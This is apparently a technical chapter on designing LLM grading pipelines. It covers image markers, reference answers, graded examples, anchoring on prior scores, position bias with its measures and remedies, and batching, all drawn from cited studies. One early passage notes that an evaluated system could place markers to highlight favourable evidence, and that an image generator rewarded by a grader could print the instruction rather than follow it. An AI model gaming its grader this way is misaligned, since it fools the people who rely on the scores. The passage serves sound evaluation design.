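### Choosing a marker

A thin outline with a number just outside the target is a sensible starting point, because it hides little and doesn't suggest whether the target is good or bad. A word such as "correct", or the name of the requested object, is riskier. Size and label position deserve more attention than color. Drawing the marker after resizing the image also helps, because a two-pixel line becomes less than one pixel wide when a 3840-pixel-wide screenshot shrinks to 1456 pixels. No style suits every model, so a builder can compare two or three on the same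 items with the grader the pipeline will use.

Sending an unmarked copy beside the marked one lets the grader see anything the marker covers. Ma and colleagues cite UFO, an agent system that receives both versions of each screenshot, which doubles the image tokens. Adding only an unmarked crop of the marked area uses fewer tokens. But a clean copy may do little to reduce the marker's influence as a claim about the image, because the grader still sees the marker. Feng and colleagues advise benchmark builders to publish clean images with the marker coordinates. A grading pipeline can store its evidence the same way, then redraw the markers in another style without having to recover the original pixels.

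Who places the marker may matter more than its style. A program that logs clicks or compares pixels can place markers without any information about the desired verdict. A detection model can miss the relevant region, and a person who knows the instruction may box whatever seems to satisfy it. The system under evaluation should not place the markers, because it could highlight favorable evidence and leave out the rest. A pipeline that grades generated images also needs to check for text that repeats the instruction, because an image generator trained with the grader's scores as rewards could learn to print the instruction instead of following it.

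## Adding reference answers and graded examples

Markers direct a grader to evidence it already has. A builder can also give the grader something to compare the item with, such as the reference answer to the science question. For visual work, this can be a reference image, such as the photo an image editor started from. A graded example is a different item from the one being graded, shown with its correct verdict.

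*Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that uses both a reference answer and graded examples. The prompt comes from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. It first gives examples of answers that count as correct, incorrect and not attempted, then asks the grader to compare a new answer with the reference. The reference supplies a fact that the grader may not know, and the examples set the standard, for instance by showing how to grade a noncommittal answer. Either can also bias the verdict. A grader may fail a good answer because it differs from the reference, or pass a poor one because most of the examples passed.

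All the items in a batch share the same graded examples, so the examples add the most input tokens per item when items are graded alone. In the earlier case of student answers, four graded examples of 70 tokens each would raise the input from 460 tokens to 740 for an answer graded alone, but only from 76 to about 87 per answer in a batch of 25.

### One acceptable answer or many

Kumar and colleagues, who measured what graders gain from seeing the source, also tested reference answers. On 310 news summaries, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the article, a human-written reference summary, both or neither:

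| Shown beside the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference | 95% | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Showing the grader only the reference worked no better than showing it neither the reference nor the article. Adding the reference to the article removed 82% of the precision gained from showing the article alone, even though the reference was a correct summary.

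The likely reason is that an article has many acceptable summaries. Suppose an article reports that a council will close a bridge on Monday for six weeks of repairs costing £2 million. The reference summary reads, "The bridge will close on Monday for six weeks." A second summary reads, "The bridge will close on Monday. Repairs will cost £2 million." Both are accurate, but the reference does not mention the cost, so a grader that checks summaries against the reference flags the second summary's last sentence as unsupported.

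Suppose an article has n facts worth reporting, the reference covers r of them, and another accurate summary picks its facts at random. A grader that flags everything missing from the reference will flag, on average, a share 1 − r/n of that summary's correct sentences. With ten facts and a reference that covers four, that is 60%. The share is lower for real summaries because writers favor the same main facts, so their summaries overlap more. If a question has only one acceptable answer, the reference covers all of it and the grader doesn't make this error.

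This explains why a reference can mislead, but not why the grader kept using it when the article was available. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article for the relevant passage, though they present this as an interpretation. They did not test whether telling the grader that other summaries are acceptable would help.

References helped on questions with one correct answer. On 500 pairs of correct and invented answers, the grader's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the reference nor the supporting knowledge, 0.852 with the knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. Adding the reference to the knowledge raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. The reference has an advantage here because a correct answer largely repeats it. The share of invented answers that the grader caught is a fairer comparison, and it differed less, at 88% with the reference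 and 85% with the knowledge.

Repeat runs gave nearly the same results on both tasks. But the comparison covers one grader and one dataset of each kind, and Kumar and colleagues treat the question-answering test as exploratory.

### References that contradict what the model believes

A grader can also compare an answer with one it generates itself. When Kumar and colleagues gave a grader the question but not the supporting knowledge, it flagged 54% of the correct answers, compared with 20% when it was given only the answer. They suggest that the question led the model to generate an answer and use it as a reference, although the two prompts also differed in wording.

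Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested how a grader performs when the model's belief conflicts with the reference it receives. They took questions from four datasets, replaced each correct reference with a wrong one, and wrote candidate answers to match each version. The grader had to pass the answer that matched the reference it was given and fail the other, so a grader that followed instructions would do equally well with correct and wrong references.

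GPT-4o often failed to grade by the reference it was given when that reference was wrong. On science questions, 98.5% of its verdicts were right with the original references, but only 49.8% were right with wrong references drawn at random from other questions. The typical mistake was to reject an answer that matched the wrong reference. More plausible wrong references caused a smaller drop, of 22 points. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset with either kind of wrong reference. Size alone did not help, but reasoning may have. With random references on science questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49 points, while its reasoning version lost 14.

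These models could follow a wrong reference when they agreed with it. When Lee and colleagues used a grader's own mistaken answer as the reference, the drop nearly disappeared. Changing the prompt helped less. With random references on science questions, a firmer instruction to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34. Adding graded examples left it at 49, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.

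Whether a grader should follow the reference depends on why it disagrees with it. If a fact has changed since the model's training, the reference is right and GPT-5's behavior is what a builder wants. If the reference is wrong, the same behavior passes answers that repeat the mistake and fails correct ones, whereas GPT-4o would sometimes have overruled the reference. Checking references therefore matters more with a grader that follows them more faithfully. One way to do this is perhaps to grade a sample without references and have a person review the verdicts that differ.

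### Reference images

Vu and colleagues, whose graders compare crops of computer vision outputs, found that most graders benefited from a reference image. The original figures for 205 of their questions include one, such as the input photo. These are the shares of verdicts that matched the claims in the source papers:

| Grader | Without reference image | With reference image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 46% | 37% |
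| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 50% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 55% | 63% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 57% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 60% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 75% |

The prompts with a reference image also restored wording that the standard prompts had cut short, but this change alone shifted no grader's result by more than 2.6 points. MiMo's gain is within the margin of error. The loss for Gemma-4-E4B, the smallest model, is probably real, but it could be anywhere from 1 to 16 points. Vu and colleagues did not establish the cause, though a small model may have trouble keeping track of another set of images.

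An input photo is closer to a source than to a sample answer because it shows what the outputs had to preserve. The reference summaries showed only one good way to do the task. This difference may be why the photo helped the larger graders on a task with many acceptable outputs.

A reference image may also partly make up for using a cheaper grader. Gemma-4-31B with the image matched the papers' claims slightly more often than GPT-5.3-codex without it, but only by eight questions. The result for Gemma-4-E4B suggests this has a limit.

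### Reference answers with a score attached

A prompt can also show a scored answer to the same question, which serves as both a reference answer and a graded example. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, became interested in such prompts while evaluating a financial advice assistant. The scores of unrelated responses shifted after they added one example of a four-point response.

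In one experiment, five graders scored responses from 1 to 5, either with no reference answer or with a reference answer labeled with its score. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the response a score similar to the label. A reference labeled 5 did not have this effect, and it gave the best or nearly the best agreement with human scores.

Even so, adding a full-mark reference changed 35% to 49% of the scores, depending on the grader and dataset. This counts any change on the five-point scale, so it is not comparable with a pass-or-fail flip rate. About 46% of GPT-4o's scores changed, compared with 16% when Li and colleagues wrote the scores as Roman numerals. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.567 without a reference to 0.605 with one on the first dataset, and from 0.553 to 0.634 on the second. Some of that gain may come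 from voting, because the figures with a reference combine three calls. A builder who adds references partway through a project can expect the new scores to match human scores more closely on average, but they will not be comparable with the earlier ones.

### How many examples, and which ones

Graded examples usually improve grading, though most tests used older models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) found that randomly chosen examples reduced grading errors across three datasets. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), twenty examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.483 to 0.523 and GPT-5-nano's from 0.487 to 0.515.

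A few graded examples may be enough. *SteLLA* (2025) got its best agreement with human grades from four examples when it used clustering to make them representative. Without clustering, six examples were better than one, and ten were hardly better than six.

On assignments from a bioinformatics course, *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models graded best when given both a rubric and examples. They graded too strictly with only the rubric and too generously with only the examples.

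There is less agreement on how to choose the examples. *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) retrieves three graded answers that resemble the new one, citing an earlier finding that this improves grading. But when *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) tried retrieving similar examples, very good or very bad ones often misled the models, and grades drifted towards those of the most recent examples. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

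The type of work may explain the difference. A short answer often has a near-duplicate among the answers already graded for the same question, while two essays on the same subject can look alike and deserve different grades. Similarity can mislead with short answers too. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) notes that similarity measures often fail to separate correct reasoning from a plausible misconception in much the same words. For example, "the heavier ball lands first" is worded much like "the heavier ball does not land first". A fixed set of examples also holds every item to the same standard and can be shared across a batch.

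### The balance of verdicts among the examples

Researchers have been concerned about the mix of examples since GPT-3. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice and order of examples could move GPT-3's accuracy from near chance to near the best results of the time. The model favored whichever label was most common among the examples, and also favored answers that appeared near the end of the prompt. To correct this, the researchers asked the model about an empty input such as "N/A" and adjusted its answer probabilities until it favored no answer for that input. This method requires the probabilities, which a grader behind an API may not provide.

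Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, looked for the majority-label effect in a grader, Llama-3.1-8B. It accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos after seeing four graded examples. The answers stayed the same while the examples changed:

| Examples marked acceptable | Accepted on NExT-QA | Accepted on MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58% | 64% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66% |
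| 3 of 4 | 86% | 83% |
| *Human verdicts* | *56.5%* | *63.5%* |

Each column covers 200 answers. On NExT-QA, giving the grader three acceptable examples instead of one raised the number of accepted answers from 116 to 172, so at least 56 verdicts changed. With three examples, the grader wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that unbalanced examples can raise a grader's acceptance rate but not lower it, at least within this range. The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model and one set with three acceptable examples. That set also had a different mix of question types. Balancing the examples did not make the grader reliable, as its kappa with the human verdicts never exceeded 0.36.

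They also tried five different examples on NExT-QA, one at a time, and the share of accepted answers ranged from 53% to 71%. The model writing the answers was also given the example, so the spread is not due to the grader alone. They recommend averaging results over at least four sets of examples.

*Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) reports a similar problem with far more examples. It prompted models with 128 to 1,024 graded reasoning steps, of which 66% to 95% were correct. In one comparison, prompting caught 42 of 104 incorrect steps, while the paper's own method, which uses a separate predictor, caught 93 with the same examples. The paper did not test balanced examples, so the imbalance may not be the cause.

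*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with a short and a long "in-context" version on recent graders, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy barely changed (96.6%, 96.8% and 96.0%), but the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% to 52%, as lenient errors fell from about 330 to 249 and strict ones rose from about 76 to 226. The added text may not have been graded examples, so this shows only that a longer prompt can shift a modern grader's balance between lenient and strict errors with little change in accuracy.

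### Scores left over from earlier grading

Some pipelines show the grader an earlier verdict on the same item, for instance when it grades a revised answer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the new verdict. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, so it held no information about the text.

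Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's mean score fell by 0.71 points and its acceptance rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's mean fell by 0.41 points and its acceptance rate by 14 percentage points. The scores from the two larger Llama models hardly changed.

Whether a grader sees a prior score may matter more than how high that score is. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.0 with no information about earlier attempts and 4.4 with a prior score, almost regardless of whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on a summarization task, each extra point in the prior score raised the new score by 0.27. The attempt number may also have affected the scores. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not test prior scores above the pass mark.

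A wrong label had a similar effect in a test on real messages that a company checks for compliance. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of an older classifier's errors without seeing the classifier's label, and 11% when it saw the label. The researchers also attached wrong labels to messages that the classifier had judged correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these right without a label, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of them when it was shown.

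Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier verdict worked on the compliance messages, where accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was shown. It did not work on the summarization task, where the prior score lowered the new one by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. Step-by-step reasoning increased that drop to 0.63.

A warning can also make a grader ignore useful material, as the warnings about an incomplete record in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* may have done. A prior score is easier to handle. The grader seldom needs it, so the pipeline can keep it in its logs and leave it out of the prompt. Prior scores are harder to leave out in a batch, where the grader's verdicts on earlier items remain in view and may act as examples for later ones.

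## Ordering the answers and criteria

In a pairwise comparison, the prompt has to show one answer first, and graders often favor an answer because of its place in the prompt. Researchers call this position bias.

Position bias can be very one-sided. In *BayesJudge* (2026), three graders compared pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in 142 cases, split more evenly between the second summary (68) and the first (38). Position bias also affects grading with longer lists of answers, and with rubrics, where the grader sees one answer and chooses from a list of scores.

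### Telling position bias from random variation

Some verdicts can change even without a swap, so a builder running a swap test should also repeat the original order to get a noise baseline. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) did this in *Will the Judge Flip?* with four small open-weight graders on 100 pairs. Repeating the order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the grader. The graders always chose the most probable next token, so identical repeats were expected. Graders that sample their output need several repeats.

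A very high reversal rate rules out noise as the only cause, even without repeated calls. Suppose a grader ignores position and picks the answer it prefers with probability p in each call. Its two verdicts then differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses this limit to interpret its finding that 55.4% of swapped pairs produced different winners. A reversal rate below 50% isn't enough to distinguish noise from position bias.

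Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, use three measures:

- **Repetition stability** is the share of repeated calls that return the most common verdict for a prompt, averaged over prompts.
- **Position consistency** is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders.
- **Preference fairness** shows which position gains from the reversals. It runs from −1, if the grader always picks the first answer, to 1, if it always picks the second. For pairs without ties, the published formula reduces to (s − f)/n, where f and s are the numbers of reversals that favor the first and second position, and n is the number of pairs.

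In this invented example, a grader compares answers X and Y to five questions, three times in each order:

| Question | Winners with X first | Winners with Y first | Outcome, from the first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, X, X | X, X, X | X wins in both orders |
| 2 | Y, Y, Y | Y, Y, Y | Y wins in both orders |
| 3 | X, X, X | Y, Y, Y | Reversal, favors first position |
| 4 | X, X, X | Y, Y, X | Reversal, favors first position |
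| 5 | Y, Y, X | X, X, X | Reversal, favors second position |

The grader gave the same verdict in all three runs for eight of the ten prompts and in two of three runs for the other two, so repetition stability is 0.93. Position consistency is only 2/5, or 0.4, and preference fairness is (1 − 2)/5, or −0.2. The grader would look dependable to a builder who only repeated calls, even though the order decides most of its verdicts.

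Order can affect a grader's verdicts even when its fairness score is near zero. In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) tested three unnamed models on pairs of answers and documents. On one dataset, a model favored the first position in 30% of pairs and the second in 33%. These preferences nearly cancel, although only 37% of the pairs had a stable winner.

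### What predicted the bias

Shi and colleagues ran 15 graders and collected more than 150,000 judgments. On MTBench, a set of general questions, the graders compared answers from 30 models with those of one baseline model. On DevBench, which covers software design, they compared the work of ten models with a human's. Each grader judged every pair in both orders. These five graders show the range, and Llama 4 Scout comes from a supplementary test:

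| Grader | MTBench: stability | Consistency | Fairness | DevBench: stability | Consistency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

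Llama 4 Scout was about as consistent as GPT-4o on general questions. On software design, however, it nearly always chose the second answer, and its verdicts almost never changed when the same comparison was repeated. A swap test on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how a grader will behave on another.

Shi and colleagues fitted a regression to both benchmarks and removed one factor at a time to find out what predicted position consistency. Unexplained variation rose by 34% without the grader's identity, by 13% without the gap in quality between the answers, and by 2% to 3% without the type of task or the model that wrote the answer. The length of the question, answers and prompt mattered very little.

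The result for the quality gap follows partly from how the researchers measured the gap, which they calculated from the graders' own verdicts. They counted a reversal as half a win for each side, which pulls the win rate toward 50% and makes the answers look closer in quality. If half of a model's comparisons reverse, its win rate must be between 25% and 75%, however good its answers are.

Four graders also picked the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in every position. Going from two answers to three lowered consistency from 0.76 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and from 0.70 to 0.34 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some decline is inevitable, because the same answer now has to win three times instead of twice. A grader choosing at random would be consistent half the time with two answers but only one time in nine with three.

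### Uncertain graders reverse more often

Other studies measure uncertainty without relying on win rates. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, changed how much five models had to go on. In one test, each model chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question in Italian, with or without the passage that contained the answer. In two others, it chose the more useful of two answers, or the more persuasive of two online arguments without the post they replied to. The figures show how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when the better option moved from first to second place:

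| Model | Question with passage | Question without passage | More useful answer | More persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 | −37 | −47 | +35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −1 | −3 | −17 | +52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | −2 | −15 | −30 | +49 |
| Gemini 2 | −2 | +7 | +5 | +30 |
| Phi-4 14B | −1 | +12 | −28 | +64 |

With clear evidence, order hardly mattered for any model except Llama. Removing the passage made order matter more, though only slightly for Gemma. Llama's figure without the passage may be inflated, because the model often failed to reply in the required format. All five models strongly favored the second argument. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned this preference from online debates, where a stronger argument often follows a weaker one.

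The probability that a grader gives its own choice shows the pattern more directly. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a commercial model that returns a verdict with probabilities and no explanation, on 27,367 pairs of political texts in both orders:

| Probability of the chosen option | Pairs | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.6% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.5% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
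| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

About 98% of the reversals came from pairs where the probability was below 0.70. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests, where changes clustered on questions whose two leading options were close in probability. The pattern held even for questions the model got wrong in every order, so lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain it.

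The direction of the bias can also depend on the quality of the options. According to *Fragile Preferences* (2025), models tended to choose the first of three good options but favored later ones when the options were weaker. GPT-4o-mini preferred the first of two résumés in the top quality tier and the second in the bottom three tiers. Adding a fixed bonus for the second position would therefore correct some of its verdicts and worsen others.

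### Why one benchmark reports such high figures

Lech Mazur (2026) announced a benchmark on April 21 in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, in both orders. In 45% of decisive pairs, the median model changed its choice of story when the order was swapped, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%. *Ingest*, a same-day description of the benchmark's code repository, lists 193 story pairs, 386 prompts and 10,422 answers, which works out to 27 models if each answered every prompt once.

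A "decisive" pair is one where the model named a winner in both orders. The prompt allowed models to leave a comparison unresolved, so the reversal rate depends partly on how often a model named a winner. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, at 20%, but was decisive in only 55% of pairs, so it reversed its verdict on about 11% of all pairs.

The stories' similarity explains much of the rest. Let q be how much better the grader finds story X than story Y, and b the advantage it gives to the first position. The grader acts as if the difference were q + b when X comes first and q − b when Y does, so swapping the order reverses the verdict whenever b is larger than q in absolute value. Mazur found that a story's rating was 0.26 points higher on average, on a scale of 1 to 7, when the model saw it first. An advantage of that size can reverse the verdict on two stories that differ by 0.1 points,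 but not on two that differ by a full point.

Noise also has more effect when the stories are similar. An unbiased grader that can't tell two stories apart chooses at random, so it reverses itself half the time when their order is swapped. The median reversal rate of 45% is therefore weak evidence of position bias on its own, although models picked the first story 63% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 reversed itself 66% of the time, which is too often for noise alone. In one example, about a midnight bakery, it chose whichever version came first.

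On more ordinary pairs, recent graders reverse far less often. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared graders on 1,850 pairs from two standard benchmarks. JEV reversed its verdict on 95 of them (5%), and GPT-6 Astra was the most stable grader. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses that contain advertising, GPT-5.4 was the only one of eight graders with no clear overall preference for either position. Mazur built his benchmark to test a weakness he had already seen in GPT-5.4, which kept favoring the first answer when he used it to compare responses.

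His figures are most relevant to pipelines with similarly close comparisons. A developer who compares two versions of one prompt, or several answers from the same model, may see many more reversals than one who compares a strong system with a weak one.

### The order of score options in a rubric

A grader choosing a score from a rubric is answering a multiple-choice question, with the scores as the options. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested whether graders favor options in certain positions. Six open-weight models scored answers, stories and summaries from four datasets on a five-point scale. For each item, the researchers listed the score descriptions in ten different orders, so that every score appeared twice in every position. A grader that ignored position would pick the score in each position 20% of the time.

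When scoring summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%). The larger GPT-OSS-120B picked each close to 20% of the time. Most rubrics list the scores from lowest to highest, so Gemma's bias toward the last option could look like lenient grading, and GPT-OSS-20B's bias toward the first could look like strict grading.

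Xu and colleagues also ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, using either the usual order of scores or the average over ten orders. The top candidate differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the grader and dataset. Some of these changes may have come from breaking ties, since whole-number scores often tie and averages seldom do. That would help explain why the top candidate still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, which had little position bias.

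Averaging scores over several orders of the score descriptions brought them closer to human ratings, mainly for graders with a strong bias. Using three orders gave 70% of the improvement gained from using ten, and five gave 87%. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%, because the same bias recurred each time. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, so a builder can shuffle the descriptions three times and average the results, which requires three times as many calls. Scales with three or five options generally produced less bias than those with two or nine.

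The order of criteria within a prompt also affects the grader's verdict, as does the order of items in a batch. Video frames are best kept in chronological order.

### Remedies and what they cost

Telling the grader to ignore position is easy but unreliable. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey reports that models in one test chose the second option more often, by over five percentage points, after being told to avoid position bias. Xu and colleagues found that a similar instruction left the bias toward certain score positions almost unchanged, while worked examples of both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. For pairwise comparisons, Padolsey found that replacing labels such as "Response A" with arbitrary ones reduced the bias by 4 to 7 points without eliminating it.

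The more dependable remedies change the order itself:

| Method | Calls per pair | Effect on the average | Effect on one verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 1 | Bias remains | Bias remains |
| Random order | 1 | Bias cancels over many pairs | Bias remains |
| Both orders, reversal counts as a tie | 2 | Bias cancels | No winner if the verdict reverses |
| Both orders, scores averaged | 2 | Bias cancels if it is equal in both orders | Bias cancels on the same condition |
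| Both orders, repeated until one answer leads | About 3 to 9 | Bias mostly cancels | Most reversals get a winner |

Suppose a grader compares systems P and Q on 100 questions. P wins in both orders on 40 questions, and Q wins in both orders on 25. On the other 35, the verdict reverses, with the grader picking the first answer both times on 30 questions and the second both times on 5. P's result then depends on how the pipeline handles order:

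| Method | Result for P |
|---|---|
| P always first | 70 wins out of 100 |
| Q always first | 45 wins out of 100 |
| Random order | 57.5 wins on average |
| Both orders, reversals worth half a win | 57.5 points out of 100 |
| Both orders, reversals dropped | 40 wins out of 65, or 61.5% |

Random order gives the same average as judging every pair twice because P is equally likely to gain or lose from its position on each of the 35 questions. The total will usually be within about three wins of 57.5. The relative error shrinks as the number of questions grows, so random order is enough to compare two systems on a large benchmark.

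Errors from random ordering can offset each other across many verdicts, but not within a single verdict. In the 35 questions, the random order alone decides the winner, so a second run with new random orders would change 17 or 18 of those verdicts on average. If the pipeline stores the verdicts as training data, 35% of its labels are effectively random, and it can identify them only by making the second call.

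Two-order judging identifies those 35 questions but doesn't settle them. If people resolved them all, P could end up with anywhere from 40 to 75 wins, so Q might still be the better system. Counting reversals as half a win pulls the result toward 50%, while dropping them keeps only the pairs that are easier for the grader. Dropping them can also change a result substantially. *Who Judges Matters* found that graders' preference for certain model families was about three times as strong among consistent pairs as among all pairs. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) reports order-sensitive pairs separately so that they aren't hidden in an average. It also counts the two calls for a pair as one observation, since treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

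A grader can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the graders were right on only 60% to 69% of the pairs where both orders agreed. When the verdict reverses with the order, exactly one of the two verdicts is right, so accuracy across both orders is always 50% for those pairs.

Averaging uses more of the information in the two verdicts if the grader also rates how much better an answer is. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2, for a first answer that is much better, to −2, for a second answer that is much better. If v₁ is the score with X first and v₂ the score with Y first, the preference for X is (v₁ − v₂)/2 and the advantage of the first position is (v₁ + v₂)/2. Suppose the grader rates X much better when X comes first and rates the pair a tie when Y comes first. The scores are 2 and 0, so the preference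 for X and the advantage of the first position are both 1. Averaging therefore rates X slightly better, whereas a rule that requires a win in both orders would count the pair as a tie. The calculation assumes equal steps between the verdicts, and it can be wrong near the ends of the scale.

More calls can settle many of the reversals. Vardasbi and colleagues judged each pair in both orders, stopped if one answer was ahead, and otherwise repeated both orders until one was. This matched the accuracy of a 24-call vote with an average of 3.1 to 9.4 calls, depending on the model and task. It works because a grader's verdicts tend to vary when its preference conflicts with its position bias, and to stay the same when the two agree. The method therefore needs a grader whose output varies. The graders in Shaik and colleagues' test repeated every verdict exactly, so more calls would only reproduce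 the same reversals.

It can be cheaper to make the extra calls only for uncertain pairs. Li, Miao and colleagues ran JEV in both orders and sent the pairs with low confidence to GPT-6 Astra, a larger model. Of 1,610 pairs, 31% went to GPT-6 Astra. This method was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra for every pair, at 41% of the cost. It needs a grader whose confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, and JEV's confidence was less informative when the wrong answer was written more elaborately than the right one.

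A builder can estimate how much order affects verdicts by having the grader judge a sample of the pipeline's own answer pairs in both orders. Comparing an answer with an exact copy of itself can miss the effect. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), graders called every such pair a tie, but order affected their verdicts once one of the two answers appeared to cite sources.

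## Grading several items in one call

In a batch, as in a pairwise comparison, each item has a position in the prompt, but the other items graded with it can also vary. Builders accept this because batching is much cheaper. In the first section's example, a batch of 25 cut the input from 460 tokens per answer to 76.

In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation, with 1 to 1,000 tweets per call, and compared the labels with those of trained research assistants. With up to 100 tweets per call, six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while token costs fell by more than 80%. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points at any batch size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, where software could not read many of their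 replies. Several models labeled tweets' topics more accurately in larger batches, perhaps because the other tweets clarified the boundaries between categories.

Pipal and colleagues point out that the error from batching is smaller than the disagreement between the two human coders, which ranged from 6% to 21%. That is a sensible standard for estimating what share of tweets discuss a topic, but it is less reassuring when the verdict determines whether a particular comment stays online or a particular student passes. They shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so their experiment does not show how often a tweet would get a different label in another batch.

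### How many decisions depend on the batch

Xie and Alanwar counted such changes on 2,000 items from each of three tasks. Graders rated the harm in social-media comments on five levels, marked short science answers on three levels, and predicted a customer's star rating from the review text. Each verdict also counted as a yes-or-no decision about whether a comment reached the level of insults or harassment aimed at a person, whether an answer was fully correct, or whether a review gave four stars or more.

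Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone and in batches of 25, with the items randomly divided into batches three times. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters later repeated the tests on harm and short answers.

For the noise baseline, Xie and Alanwar took the largest effect of three trivial changes: renaming the item labels, rewording the instruction, and running the same prompts one at a time instead of in parallel, which slightly alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic. The table shows the share of decisions that changed between two random divisions, with the noise baseline in brackets:

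| Model | Harm | Short answers | Star ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | – |
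| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | – |

On harm and short answers, new batches changed 11% to 22% of the smaller models' decisions, 6.5 to 13.3 points more than noise. They changed 6% to 15% of the larger models' decisions, 4.2 to 9.1 points more than noise. On star ratings, the changes exceeded noise by only 1.4 to 2.0 points.

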